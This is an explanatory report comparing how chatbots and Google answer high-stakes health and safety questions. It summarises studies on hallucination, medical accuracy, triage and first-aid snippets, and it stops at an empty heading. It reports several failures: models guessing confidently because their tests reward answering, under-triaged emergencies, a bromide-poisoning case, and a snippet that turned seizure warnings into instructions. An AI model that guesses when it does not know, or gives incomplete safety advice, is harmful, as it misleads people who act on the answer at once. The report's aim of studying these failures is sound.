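# Quoting, Summarizing or Generating: How AI Systems Should Answer Dangerous Factual Questions

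## Three ways to answer a factual question, and what a safe answer needs

People ask search engines and AI chatbots some factual questions where a wrong answer can injure someone, such as how to store garlic in oil, how much medicine to give a child, or what to do after a toddler swallows a cleaning product. The system can quote an authority, summarize documents it has just looked up, or generate an answer from its training alone. The choice affects which mistakes are possible and how easily the reader can catch them.

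A simpler question, how hot the inside of chicken must get before it is safe to eat, shows the difference. The US government's food-safety site, FoodSafety.gov, has a chart called *Cook to a Safe Minimum Internal Temperature*, whose row for "Chicken, turkey, and other poultry" gives 165°F (74°C). A system that copies that row, marks it as a quotation and links to the chart has produced a verbatim excerpt, an answer made of a source's exact words and shown as such.

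Another system might find the same chart and *Cook It Right*, a University of Florida guide by Dicker, Mirmahdi and Montazeri, and then write, "Cook chicken until the thickest part reaches 165°F (74°C). Keep the thermometer away from the bone, and don't judge by looks." This is grounded synthesis, an answer that a model writes in its own words from documents retrieved for the question. Here it is arguably more useful than the excerpt, because the chart includes an instruction to use a thermometer but only the Florida guide covers where to put it.

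A chatbot with no document in front of it may well reply "165°F (74°C)" too. That is free generation, an answer that the model writes from its training alone. The number is the same, but the reader has no way of telling where it came from. (There are finer grades between quoting and generating, which a later section on a Stanford experiment takes up.)

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how probable each possible next token is, where a token is a word or part of a word. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is finished. After "cook chicken to an internal temperature of", the token "165" should get a high probability, because many pages in the training text continue that way.

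The probabilities come from training. Developers first adjust the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its predictions fit a huge collection of existing text. Further training then pushes it towards helpful replies. Neither stage adds a step where the model looks up the temperature or checks it against a chart. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, stress that true and invented statements therefore come out of the same process and sound equally confident, so readers can't use tone to tell them apart.

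Some facts are much safer than others in this process. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, contrast national capitals, which training text repeats constantly, with the birthdays of obscure people. No pattern lets a model work out a birthday it has never met. In a simplified setting they prove that a model fresh from the first stage of training will get such facts wrong at a rate of at least roughly

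share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text.

If a fifth of the birthdays in a model's training data appear only once, the model can be expected to make up at least a fifth of the birthdays it gives. Later training lowers that rate. But on most of the tests developers use to compare models, "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses outscores one that admits it doesn't know.

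By this reasoning, the chicken figure is an easy case because American agencies and cooking pages publish it widely. The amount of a particular cleaner that would harm an 11-kilogram child probably appears in few places, if any.

### What retrieval adds

Retrieval is the step that finds documents or passages relevant to a question before the system shows or writes anything. The technique that joins it to a language model is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, whose system worked like this:

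1. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each, and a program turned every passage into a list of numbers representing its content.
2. A second program turned the incoming question into a list of the same kind.
3. The retriever compared the lists and kept the few passages that matched the question best.
4. The system joined each of those passages to the question, and the language model computed its next-token probabilities from the two together.

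In one version of the system, the probability of a whole answer was a weighted sum over the passages:

P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

The first factor is the retriever's estimate of how relevant a passage is, and the second is the probability that the model would write this answer given that passage. A passage that matches the question well therefore counts for more.

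Commercial systems can run the search over the live web. According to Google's instructions for developers who build on its Gemini models, the model first determines whether a search would improve the answer. If so, it writes and runs search queries, processes the results, and returns a text whose segments link to web pages. The first step matters for safety because a product with search switched on may still answer without searching, and the reader then gets free generation.

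A model that retrieves documents can still draw on its training. On one standard set of questions, the system that Lewis and colleagues built answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. This is useful for trivia, but it means that a medicine dose in a grounded synthesis may have come from the model's training rather than the retrieved documents.

A verbatim excerpt usually starts with retrieval as well. The system then selects a passage and copies it.

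### Where each kind of answer goes wrong

Retrieval can find the wrong source, and quoting that source exactly does not fix the error. Before April 2006, US federal advice was to cook whole chickens to 180°F and breasts to 170°F, according to *USDA: 165 degrees is magic number for safe poultry* (CIDRAP News, 2006). The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the part of the Department of Agriculture that oversees meat and poultry, then replaced those figures with 165°F in *Single Minimum Internal Temperature Established For Cooked Poultry* (2006). An exact quotation from a surviving copy of the older advice would be nineteen or more years out of date. The result would be no worse than a dry chicken, but only because the old temperatures were higher than the new one.

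Other official figures are lower. FSIS's *Time-Temperature Tables for Cooking Ready-to-Eat Poultry Products* says that earlier guidance to manufacturers gave 160°F for uncured poultry. That figure is genuine, but it was meant for people running processing plants. A home cook who followed it would stop five degrees below the temperature advised for consumers.

The system can also find the right page but pick the wrong passage. In the FoodSafety.gov chart, the row for beef steaks gives 145°F with three minutes' rest, a few lines above the poultry row. If a program answers the chicken question with the steak row, it quotes an official source and links to it, but the temperature is 20°F too low. The link at least lets an attentive reader notice the error.

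The characteristic danger of grounded synthesis is that it changes the source's wording. The British government's page *Cooking your food* (2017) pairs temperatures with times: 70°C for 2 minutes, 65°C for 10 minutes, 60°C for 45 minutes. A summary that keeps "60°C" but drops "45 minutes" could cause food poisoning. (The American figure needs no time because NACMCF (2006), the expert committee that recommended it, chose a temperature that works "without a time limitation".) An excerpt can also lose the time if the program cuts it off too early. But Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) point out in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* that the reader of an exact quotation only has to check that it fits its original context, while the reader of a rewritten sentence must also check the rewriting.

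A system that only copies text cannot invent a fact, though its source might have. Grounded synthesis can invent one when the model misreads the documents or fills a gap in them from its training. Free generation is the most at risk of this. The model's training text may also include old American charts, British time tables and factory guidance, and the answer doesn't show which of them shaped it.

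### Four tests of an answer

Four separate tests describe these failures more precisely than the word "accurate" does. An answer can pass any three and fail the other.

- Faithfulness: the answer contains only what its source supports, whether or not the source is right. An American cook reads "165°F, with the thermometer away from the bone", with a link to the FoodSafety.gov chart alone. The advice is good, but the chart has nothing about bones.
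- Correctness: the answer is true, whatever its source contains. "Cook a whole chicken to 180°F", quoted exactly from the federal advice of 2005, is faithful and no longer correct as the safe minimum.
- Completeness: the answer keeps the conditions, warnings and exceptions that a person needs to act on it safely. A British cook reads "the middle should reach 70°C", with no mention of the two minutes.
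- Applicability: a true statement fits the asker's own case. Health Canada's *Safe cooking temperatures* (2024) gives 74°C for chicken pieces and 82°C for a whole bird, so "chicken pieces: 74°C" is the wrong line for a Canadian who is roasting one whole.

Worledge and colleagues check faithfulness by putting "According to" and the source in front of a sentence and seeing whether the result is true. Copying a passage exactly is nearly enough to pass this check, but it doesn't make the answer correct if the passage is out of date. Completeness depends on where the excerpt begins and ends, and applicability depends on facts about the asker that may not appear in any document.

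### What makes a question high-stakes

A query is high-stakes when a wrong answer can cause serious or irreversible harm, and the asker will act on it quickly and cannot check it first. Others use similar criteria. Google's instructions to its search raters single out "Your Money or Your Life" topics, which the company defines mostly by how much a page could harm individuals or society, according to Search Engine Land (2022). Sharpton and colleagues, writing for scientists who use language models, grade the risk of an output by whether anyone can check it independently, whether the user knows enough to spot an error, and what follows if it is wrong. They leave out speed, which is reasonable for research, but speed matters a good deal in a kitchen or beside a sick child because it leaves no time to check the answer.

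The harm an error could do also affects when a system should answer at all. Kalai and colleagues consider a scoring rule in which a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses L points. Under this rule, answering is better than saying "I don't know" only if the chance of being right is above L / (1 + L). The threshold is 75% when the penalty is three points and 99% when it is 99 points, so in the second case a model that is right nineteen times in twenty should say "I don't know". Nobody can put an exact L on a poisoned child, but the greater the possible harm, the more certain a system should be before it answers.

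The chicken question is a borderline case. *Salmonella* can kill a frail person, and the cook will act within the hour, but a cook who gets a link to the chart can easily check the answer. A cook who gets only a number from a chatbot could check it just as easily, but may not bother.

### When the answer depends on the asker

The chicken question is also easy because one country's guidance can give everyone the same answer, so a system doesn't need to know anything about the cook except, perhaps, the country. American officials asked NACMCF for a single minimum temperature, and the current FSIS chart applies 165°F to breasts, wings, ground poultry and whole birds.

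A parent who writes "my child swallowed some of this" leaves out the product, the amount, the child's age and weight, how long ago it happened and whether the child has symptoms. Depending on those facts, the right advice could be to watch the child at home or to call an ambulance. Better retrieval cannot supply them, since only the parent has them. A system that finds a page on a similar cleaner and quotes it perfectly may pass the first three tests and still give the family the wrong advice.

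Two other ways to respond suit this kind of question better. One is to use rules to select a fixed answer written by experts. The experts decide in advance which facts matter, then write the questions that collect those facts, every possible answer, and the rules for choosing among the answers. A program asks the parent the questions, applies the rules and displays the matching text. Because no model composes the text, the experts can review each answer before any parent reads it. However, the program has no answer for a product or combination that the experts did not foresee, and a parent who misreads the label will get the wrong answer. Some poison centers use such rules for triage, which means deciding whether a person can stay at home, should call a specialist or must go to a hospital.

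The other is referral, which directs the asker to a human expert or an emergency service, either instead of an answer or along with one. A specialist can ask questions nobody wrote down in advance and notice when the caller has misunderstood. But a system that refers every cook with a thermometer to a hotline is useless to most of them, and a hotline provides an expert only when it is staffed. When FSIS announced the 165°F rule, it gave out the number of its Meat and Poultry Hotline, which was open from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. Eastern Time, Monday to Friday. Callers outside those hours got recorded messages. A recording was probably enough for someone roasting a chicken, but a parent with a poisoned child needs to reach a person at any hour.

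## Chatbots answering health and medication questions from memory

A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbor was poisoning him. He was very thirsty but suspicious of any water the staff offered. Over the next day he grew more paranoid, began to hallucinate and tried to escape, and the hospital put him on an involuntary psychiatric hold.

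His chloride reading was oddly high, but the hospital's standard chloride test also reacts to bromide. After talking to poison-control specialists, his doctors suspected bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was a familiar diagnosis in the early 20th century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide. A bromide test found 1,700 milligrams per liter, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

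As he improved, the man explained that he had been reading about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to cut the chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still stable two weeks after he left.

Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025) published the case as *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They established the poisoning but not what the chatbot wrote, because they had no access to the conversation. Based on the dates, they think the patient used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. He had read in its output that bromide can replace chloride, though they add that this was "likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, the reply included bromide and mentioned that context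 matters, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

Repeating the question once gives only weak evidence of what the man saw, since the same model can give different answers to different people. But it does show how he could have been harmed without reading anything false. Bromide can replace chloride in some uses. If the answer said only that, it was correct but did not apply to him, because he wanted a substitute he could eat. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms, which say its services are not meant for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

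A chatbot has also reportedly identified a poisonous plant as edible. Cases like these show that people can receive dangerous answers and act on them, but measuring how often chatbots give such answers requires systematic tests. Several of those tests used finished products, which may search the web before answering. When they did, they produced grounded synthesis rather than free generation, so the scores below measure the products' performance and only partly reflect what the models learned in training.

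### Questions designed to mislead

Nicholas Tiller, a researcher at Harbor-UCLA Medical Center, and colleagues published the harshest recent results in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. They asked five chatbots 50 questions each, with ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The chatbots were the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and DeepSeek as of February 2025.

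The team wrote the questions to "strain" the models towards misinformation or bad advice, according to the announcement by the publisher, BMJ Group, *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*. One question, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026), was how much raw milk to drink for health benefits. A good answer has to reject the premise before discussing any amount. Two experts on each topic rated the answers. They counted an answer as problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

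CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that, by that standard, 49.6% of the 250 answers were problematic (30% somewhat and 19.6% highly). Of the 49 highly problematic answers, 40 were replies to open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, and nine were replies to closed questions, which often had a single right answer. A plausible reason is that a list leaves more room for error, and one bad item is enough to make the whole answer problematic.

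The chatbots refused to answer only two of the 250 questions. Both refusals came from Meta AI, on anabolic steroids and on alternatives to chemotherapy. Newsday reports that 56% of ChatGPT's answers included a caveat or a suggestion to consult a professional. The team also asked for scientific references, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list (a later section covers citations that don't support the answer).

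The 49.6% is probably too high for ordinary questions put to current products. Tiller's team acknowledges that not all real questions are adversarial and that its approach may have overstated the problem. The models it tested are also nearly two years old. In March 2026, Siebielec and Raciborski gave four chatbots 90 multiple-choice questions about vaccination from a government website (*Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*, 2026). Accuracy ranged from 86% for ChatGPT to 98% for Gemini. That test was much easier, though, and vaccines were the topic on which the chatbots in Tiller's study had done best.

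*Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested newer versions on a wrist injury, and its results are perhaps closer to what a patient would see. Eight of 44 answers contained inaccurate or misleading information. All eight came from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none came from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. No answer met the criterion for potentially harmful advice.

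It is unclear how much of Tiller's result reflects free generation. The team attributes the result to chatbots not accessing real-time data by default. But Gemini, for example, can optionally search the web, so some of the 250 answers may have drawn on web pages.

### Changing diabetes medicines for Ramadan

A question about changing a medicine needs a more precise answer, because the answer is a dose or a time. During Ramadan, fasting Muslims don't eat or drink from dawn to sunset, which can be 10 to 20 hours. For a person with diabetes, the wrong dose of insulin during the fast can lower blood sugar dangerously. The International Diabetes Federation and the Diabetes and Ramadan International Alliance publish guidelines on how to adjust each drug.

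Alomair, Alsuwayq and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice*, wrote 23 questions as a patient or relative might ask them. Each gave the patient's age, type of diabetes, medicines and doses. The researchers put every question to the free web versions of ChatGPT (running GPT-5.3), Gemini (Flash 3.1) and Microsoft Copilot, in English and in Arabic, on March 1, 2026 and again two weeks later. This produced 276 answers, which they scored against the guidelines:

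- 213 answers (77.2%) were fully consistent with the guidelines.
- 33 (12.0%) were partly consistent.
- 30 (10.9%) contradicted the guidelines or contained a harmful recommendation.

The worst category made up 13.8% of the Arabic answers and 8.0% of the English ones. With so few answers, that difference could be due to chance, as could the differences between the three chatbots.

The worst accuracy category, which held 30 answers (10.9%), combines contradicting the guidelines with being harmful, so 10.9% is not the share of answers that could hurt someone. On a separate safety scale, 91% of all the answers got full marks, so at least four of those 30 must have received the top safety score. Presumably they departed from the guidelines in ways the scorer did not consider dangerous. Even so, an error rate near one in ten is high for advice about insulin.

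The answers were also unstable. When the researchers repeated a question two weeks later, the accuracy score matched the first one only 67.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when scores match no more often than chance and 1 when they match perfectly, was 0.20. Some of this inconsistency may come from the scoring rather than the chatbots, since each answer got a single score from someone who knew which chatbot had written it.

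Alomair and colleagues list web search as a function of Gemini and Copilot, but not of ChatGPT. Out of 92 answers each across both languages, ChatGPT had 12 in the worst category, Gemini had 10 and Copilot had 8. These counts are not evidence that searching helped, because the gaps are small and nobody recorded which answers followed a search.

These questions were also unusually complete. A relative who writes "can my dad fast, he's on insulin" leaves out most of the details the researchers included.

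### Disclaimers and advice to see a doctor

When a chatbot's answer may be wrong, the simplest safeguard is to tell the user to consult a professional. In 2025, after the bromide case, OpenAI said it was training its products to prompt people to seek professional advice, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*.

Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) measured how often models do this in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. They used 227 real questions about undiagnosed symptoms that patients had sent to online medical services. A doctor and a psychologist agreed to classify 77 as low urgency, 110 as intermediate and 40 as high. On July 5, 2025, the team sent every question to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 and collected 908 answers. They used the companies' APIs with a one-line instruction ("You are a helpful assistant")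 and report no search tool, so this is probably the closest of these studies to pure free generation.

GPT-4o then graded each answer on a five-point scale: no disclaimer (1), a general disclaimer (2), advice to see a doctor if things get worse (3), plain advice to see a doctor (4) and advice to do so urgently (5). The team had first compared GPT-4o's grades with those of two doctors on 240 of the answers and found moderate to substantial agreement.

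About 97% of the answers contained some kind of referral. Just under 90% of answers from Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and GPT-4o advised seeing a doctor outright or urgently, compared with 74% from DeepSeek V3. All four models gave stronger referrals as the questions became more urgent.

The counts behind that trend are less reassuring. GPT-4o advised urgent care in 23 answers, two of them to low-urgency questions, so at least 19 of the 40 high-urgency questions got milder advice. Claude Sonnet 4 erred the other way. It gave 87 urgent referrals, at least 47 of them for questions that human raters had not rated high-urgency. These numbers are rough because another model did the grading, but a patient told to "see a doctor immediately" can't tell whether the chatbot tends to advise urgent care too rarely or too often.

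Reis and colleagues did not check whether the medical advice was right. Girish Nadkarni and colleagues at Mount Sinai tested whether the urgency of the advice matched the severity of the case, as Riddle (2026) describes in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*. In 52% of the emergencies, the chatbot treated the problem as less serious than it was. In one case, it failed to send a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis and impending respiratory failure to the emergency department. Nadkarni said it handled textbook emergencies well but had trouble when the timing was harder to judge. In a test of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health reported by Healthcare Brew (2026), the chatbot sent none of the patients without an emergency to the emergency room, but it advised 64% of those who only needed rest at home to do something like book an appointment. OpenAI objected that the test's design does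 not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT for health.

It is also uncertain whether a referral changes what people do. Reis and colleagues cite one study in which disclaimers had little effect and another in which people who heard one were more likely to contact a professional. About 14 million Americans have skipped a visit to a health-care provider because of something they learned from AI, according to a West Health and Gallup survey described in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

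### What happens when ordinary people do the asking

In all the tests described so far, researchers wrote or selected the questions, and experts or models judged the answers. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) instead reports a randomized trial that measured what people decided after talking to a chatbot. The paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, but the data come from August to October 2024.

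Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right next step for each from five options: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might involve. The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, most often the National Health Service's.

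Each participant read a scenario as though it were happening to them, chose a next step and named the conditions behind the choice. The conditions answer counted as correct if at least one condition matched the doctors' list. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

The team also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models. The first two columns of results below come from those runs, and the last column comes from the participants' conversations.

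| Model | Right next step, full scenario | Relevant condition named, full scenario | Relevant condition named in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Given the full scenario, the models nearly always named a relevant condition but picked the right next step only a little over half the time. Naming a disease seems to be much easier for them than judging how quickly someone needs help.

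The participants did worse than the models alone. Whichever of the three chatbots they used, they named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their responses and gave the right next step in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well on the next step and better on the conditions. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* puts the control group's figure for conditions at more than 40%. So, on average, the people using chatbots would have done no worse by searching the web and reading the results.

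In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message described only part of the problem. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who mentioned severe stomach pains lasting an hour but left out details about where they were and how often they came. The model suggested indigestion, but the scenario was about gallstones.

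Sometimes the model was at fault. In two of the 30 conversations, it first gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In one conversation, it recommended a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency line to a person in Britain.

The best-known example lies somewhere between the two. Two participants using GPT-4o had a scenario about a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill. One described suddenly developing "the worst headache ever", with a stiff neck and trouble with light, and was told to go to the emergency room. The other described a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and light that hurt, and was told to rest in a dark room and consider a painkiller. The second message left out how suddenly the pain began, but it included the other symptoms, and the model could have asked how the headache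 started.

Participants also missed correct answers when choosing among the model's suggestions. Conversations contained an average of 2.21 possible conditions, of which 34.0% were correct. The participants' final lists were shorter, averaging 1.33 conditions, but barely more accurate, at 38.7%. A relevant condition came up in about two-thirds of conversations, or slightly more, but participants named one in only about half of those. Asked to justify a decision, one participant wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident", but a confident tone is little help when the model uses the same tone for right and wrong answers.

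Command R+ searched the open internet before it answered, so its group was using grounded synthesis, but its users did no better than the rest. That makes sense if the main problem was that people told the model too little about their symptoms, because a web search can't supply the missing details. The trial is therefore weaker evidence about free generation than about any system that answers before asking enough questions.

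Another study described in The Philadelphia Inquirer supports the same conclusion without using human patients. In 2025, researchers at Mass General Brigham gave 21 models 29 cases. The models were wrong 80% of the time when they had to list possible causes from limited information, but did well when given fuller details.

Bean's participants acted out invented illnesses for £2.25. Someone in real pain might describe it better, or might panic and describe it worse, and the trial doesn't show which.

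### Do newer models fix this?

In response to the trial, OpenAI said that the models behind ChatGPT are now significantly better at health questions than the one Bean and colleagues tested, which it has since retired, The Star reported. According to the company's data, the current models are also about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question, which was needed in the headache case.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) gives more detail on GPT-5.5 Instant, which has been free to all ChatGPT users since May 2026. Physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those of both the physicians and the older models. The model also missed fewer warning signs and failed less often to ask for context it needed. In real use, the share of health answers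 with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months, but OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate.

These are large improvements in the answers, and there is no good reason to assume that GPT-5.5 would repeat GPT-4o's mistakes. But they don't show whether people make better decisions with it. Bean and colleagues found that the usual substitutes for human testing, medical-exam questions and simulated patients, did not predict what their participants would do. On some scenarios, models scored above 80% on relevant exam questions while their users were right less than 20% of the time. Simulated patients played by GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and they did well on different scenarios than people did. Having a panel of physicians read the answers is a third substitute. It may be a better one, particularly if the newer models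 do draw out the missing symptoms, but only another trial with ordinary users would show whether it is.

### How often a model guesses

Tiller's complaint that chatbots almost never admit to not knowing something can be checked on current models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis does so with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that a model can either answer or decline. The firm calls its measure the "hallucination rate":

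hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions the model did not answer correctly

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, not among all its answers. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, a rate of 59% means that it answers about 24 of the remaining 40 incorrectly and declines to answer the other 16. A rate of 4% means that it answers only one or two incorrectly. The rate doesn't measure how many questions a model can answer correctly, since a model that declined nearly every question would score close to zero.

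In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The effort settings differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but such a wide gap between leading models suggests that guessing is not inherent to the technology. One would expect this if, as Kalai and colleagues argue, models guess because developers' tests reward it.

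These results suggest that when a fact is missing from its training, such as the toxic amount of an obscure cleaner, GPT-6.2 Astra is more likely to give a wrong answer than to say it doesn't know, and Claude Opus 5.5 is about equally likely to do either. They don't measure how often either model gives dangerous medical advice. A low rate of such wrong answers would not have saved the participant with the terrible headache. GPT-4o could connect a sudden headache and a stiff neck with a bleed in the brain, as its answer to the other participant shows, but it lacked a fact about the patient and didn't ask for it.

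## Google's health answers: from quoted snippets to AI Overviews

Many people take their health questions to a search engine rather than a chatbot. In an Ipsos survey for the Patient Information Forum (PIF), a British body for health information professionals, 50% of people used Google to look for health information. The figure appears in *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, a report PIF and two charities compiled in May 2025.

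Google can answer a health question in two ways above its usual list of links. A featured snippet is a verbatim excerpt from one web page, while an AI Overview is a summary grounded in several pages. Snippets are older, and Google added AI Overviews for everyone in the US in May 2024. Both appear in the same part of the screen, so they offer a rare comparison of quoting and summarizing in everyday use, though not a controlled one, because Google's systems determine which questions get which kind of answer.

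### How featured snippets work

Google's help pages describe a featured snippet as a short excerpt from a website, shown when the company thinks a brief passage can give people the answer they want. Its systems pick the passage based on how well it answers the question and how helpful it is. The user sees a paragraph, a list or a table, with a link to the source page. Similar excerpts appear under "People also ask", a list of related questions that expand when clicked.

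Birkun and Gautam (2023), in *Dr. Google's Advice on First Aid*, note that Google has not disclosed exactly how it chooses the text for its snippets, and that it sometimes reads a snippet aloud after a voice search. The listener then hears only the excerpt and has no surrounding page to check.

Google removes snippets that break its policies, and finds some of them through user reports. Under one policy, snippets shouldn't contradict expert consensus on medical questions. But a snippet from a page that agrees with the consensus can still contradict it.

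### The seizure snippet

In October 2021, Google showed a snippet about seizures from a hospital's web page. The snippet included a list of actions from the page but left out its "do not" heading, so the warnings looked like instructions. TechYes' *Google search featured snippets update false premises consensus results*, a repost of an August 2022 article from The Verge, calls the result "the precise opposite of good advice".

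The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes a similar list in *First Aid for Seizures*. It warns against holding the person down, putting anything in their mouth, giving mouth-to-mouth breaths during the seizure, and offering food or water before they are fully alert. Restraint can injure the person, an object in the mouth can damage their teeth or jaw, and food or water can choke them. If a summary drops the "don't", all four sound like plausible first aid that a frightened reader would have little reason to doubt.

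Every word in the hospital snippet came from the hospital, but the excerpt still fails the test of faithfulness. If we put "According to the hospital" in front of "hold the person down", as Worledge and colleagues suggest, the resulting sentence is false. Even an exact copy can mislead if the program leaves out a heading that the passage's meaning depends on.

The source's wording also matters. Each line of the CDC's list starts with "Don't", so it would keep its meaning if a program dropped the heading or cut the list short. When a list has a single "do not" at the top, dropping those words can reverse the meaning of every item. Publishers of safety advice could reduce this risk with very little effort by repeating the negative in each item.

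Google announced two changes to snippets in August 2022. It would use AI to check whether several high-quality sources agreed on a fact before featuring it, Gizmodo reported. It had also trained its systems to spot questions with false premises, such as "when did Snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln", which a snippet had once answered with the date of Lincoln's death. According to TechYes, Google said this training had cut such snippets by 40%, but Pandu Nayak, its vice president of search, acknowledged that neither system would have helped with the seizure answer. This is probably because reliable pages about seizures mention the same forbidden actions, so a program that compares the words on those pages could find agreement without detecting that they all warn against those actions.

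### Ten searches for first aid

The seizure snippet was a single answer that someone noticed because it was so obviously wrong. Birkun and Gautam looked for less obvious faults. Between December 28, 2022, and January 9, 2023, they ran ten English queries on Google, with the United Kingdom as the search region. Each query combined "what to do" or "how to help" with bleeding, chest pain, choking, not breathing or seizure. For each one, they collected the featured snippet and up to ten "People also ask" answers, because they thought someone in an emergency was unlikely to read more.

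This gave them 98 items. They excluded 66, mainly because the text did not address the query. The query "how to help not breathing" produced no eligible items. Removing duplicates left 27 answers about first aid for adults.

The two authors independently compared each answer with a checklist based on the 2020 first-aid guidelines of the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies. They marked every instruction on the checklist as complete, incomplete or absent, and settled disagreements by discussion. They then did the same for the web article behind each answer, which helps separate what Google's program left out from what the article never contained.

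The answers lacked many important steps. Only one of the five choking answers included encouraging the person to cough, and none mentioned cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if the person became unresponsive. Most answers about someone who was not breathing had no clear instructions on chest compressions, and none mentioned a defibrillator. No chest-pain answer suggested avoiding physical activity.

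Eighteen of the 27 answers (66.7%) also included directions that were potentially harmful or unsuitable for an untrained person. Some recommended baking soda, cold packs or hot drinks for chest pain. Others recommended a tourniquet for bleeding, or rescue breaths for someone who was not breathing, which the guidelines reserve for trained people. A few of these judgments depend on the choice of guideline. For example, Birkun and Gautam count rolling a person onto their side during a seizure as a fault, but some other first-aid authorities recommend it.

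The source articles did better on every measure below. Each percentage is how often a checklist instruction appeared, on average, and each range runs from the worst-covered emergency to the best.

| | Google's 27 answers | Their source articles |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to call emergency services | 3 | 22 |
| Average instruction given in full | 0% (choking) to 19.5% (seizure) | 16.7% (chest pain) to 47.6% (bleeding) |
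| Average instruction given at least in part | 10% (chest pain) to 25% (not breathing) | 26.7% (chest pain) to 60% (choking) |

In the first row, 24 of the 27 answers lacked an instruction to call for help. For five of those, the source article gave no number to call, so no excerpt could have included one. The other 19, about four-fifths, came from articles that did give a number, but Google's program left the instruction out.

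Birkun and Gautam think this happened because the program quotes the single passage that most closely resembles the question. For a question about how to help someone who is choking, that passage may not include the instruction to call an ambulance, which may be in another paragraph. They expect people in an emergency to follow the prominent text rather than click through to the article, although they did not test this.

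Low scores for completeness are partly built into the method, because a short excerpt can't hold a whole first-aid checklist. But even a short excerpt has room for "call 999", which is probably the most useful instruction it could include, and limited space doesn't explain the mention of baking soda.

Extracting snippets more carefully would not fix faults in the source pages. Even for bleeding, which the articles covered best, the average instruction appeared in full in fewer than half of them. Some articles contained harmful recommendations, and some gave instructions meant for trained people without making that clear. Since snippets are copied from pages, the home remedies for chest pain must have come from the pages too. The study doesn't show how many of the 18 bad answers came from bad pages rather than from passages copied without their heading or a condition.

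An emergency number copied from an article may also be wrong for the reader's country. Of the 22 articles that gave a number, 14 gave the American 911, seven gave the British 999 and one gave New Zealand's 111. All three answers that included an instruction to call gave 911, although the search region was the UK. If Google had copied the number from every article that had one, only seven of the 27 answers would have included 999.

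Twenty-seven answers to ten English queries are a small sample, and Google has changed its systems since. But the paper's proposed remedy does not depend on the exact percentages. The paper suggests that search engines stop assembling first-aid answers automatically from different websites and instead use a single set that experts write and keep up to date, which is the fixed kind of answer described at the start. AI would then have a narrower job, such as translating the text, inserting the local emergency number or finding the nearest defibrillator.

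### What AI Overviews changed

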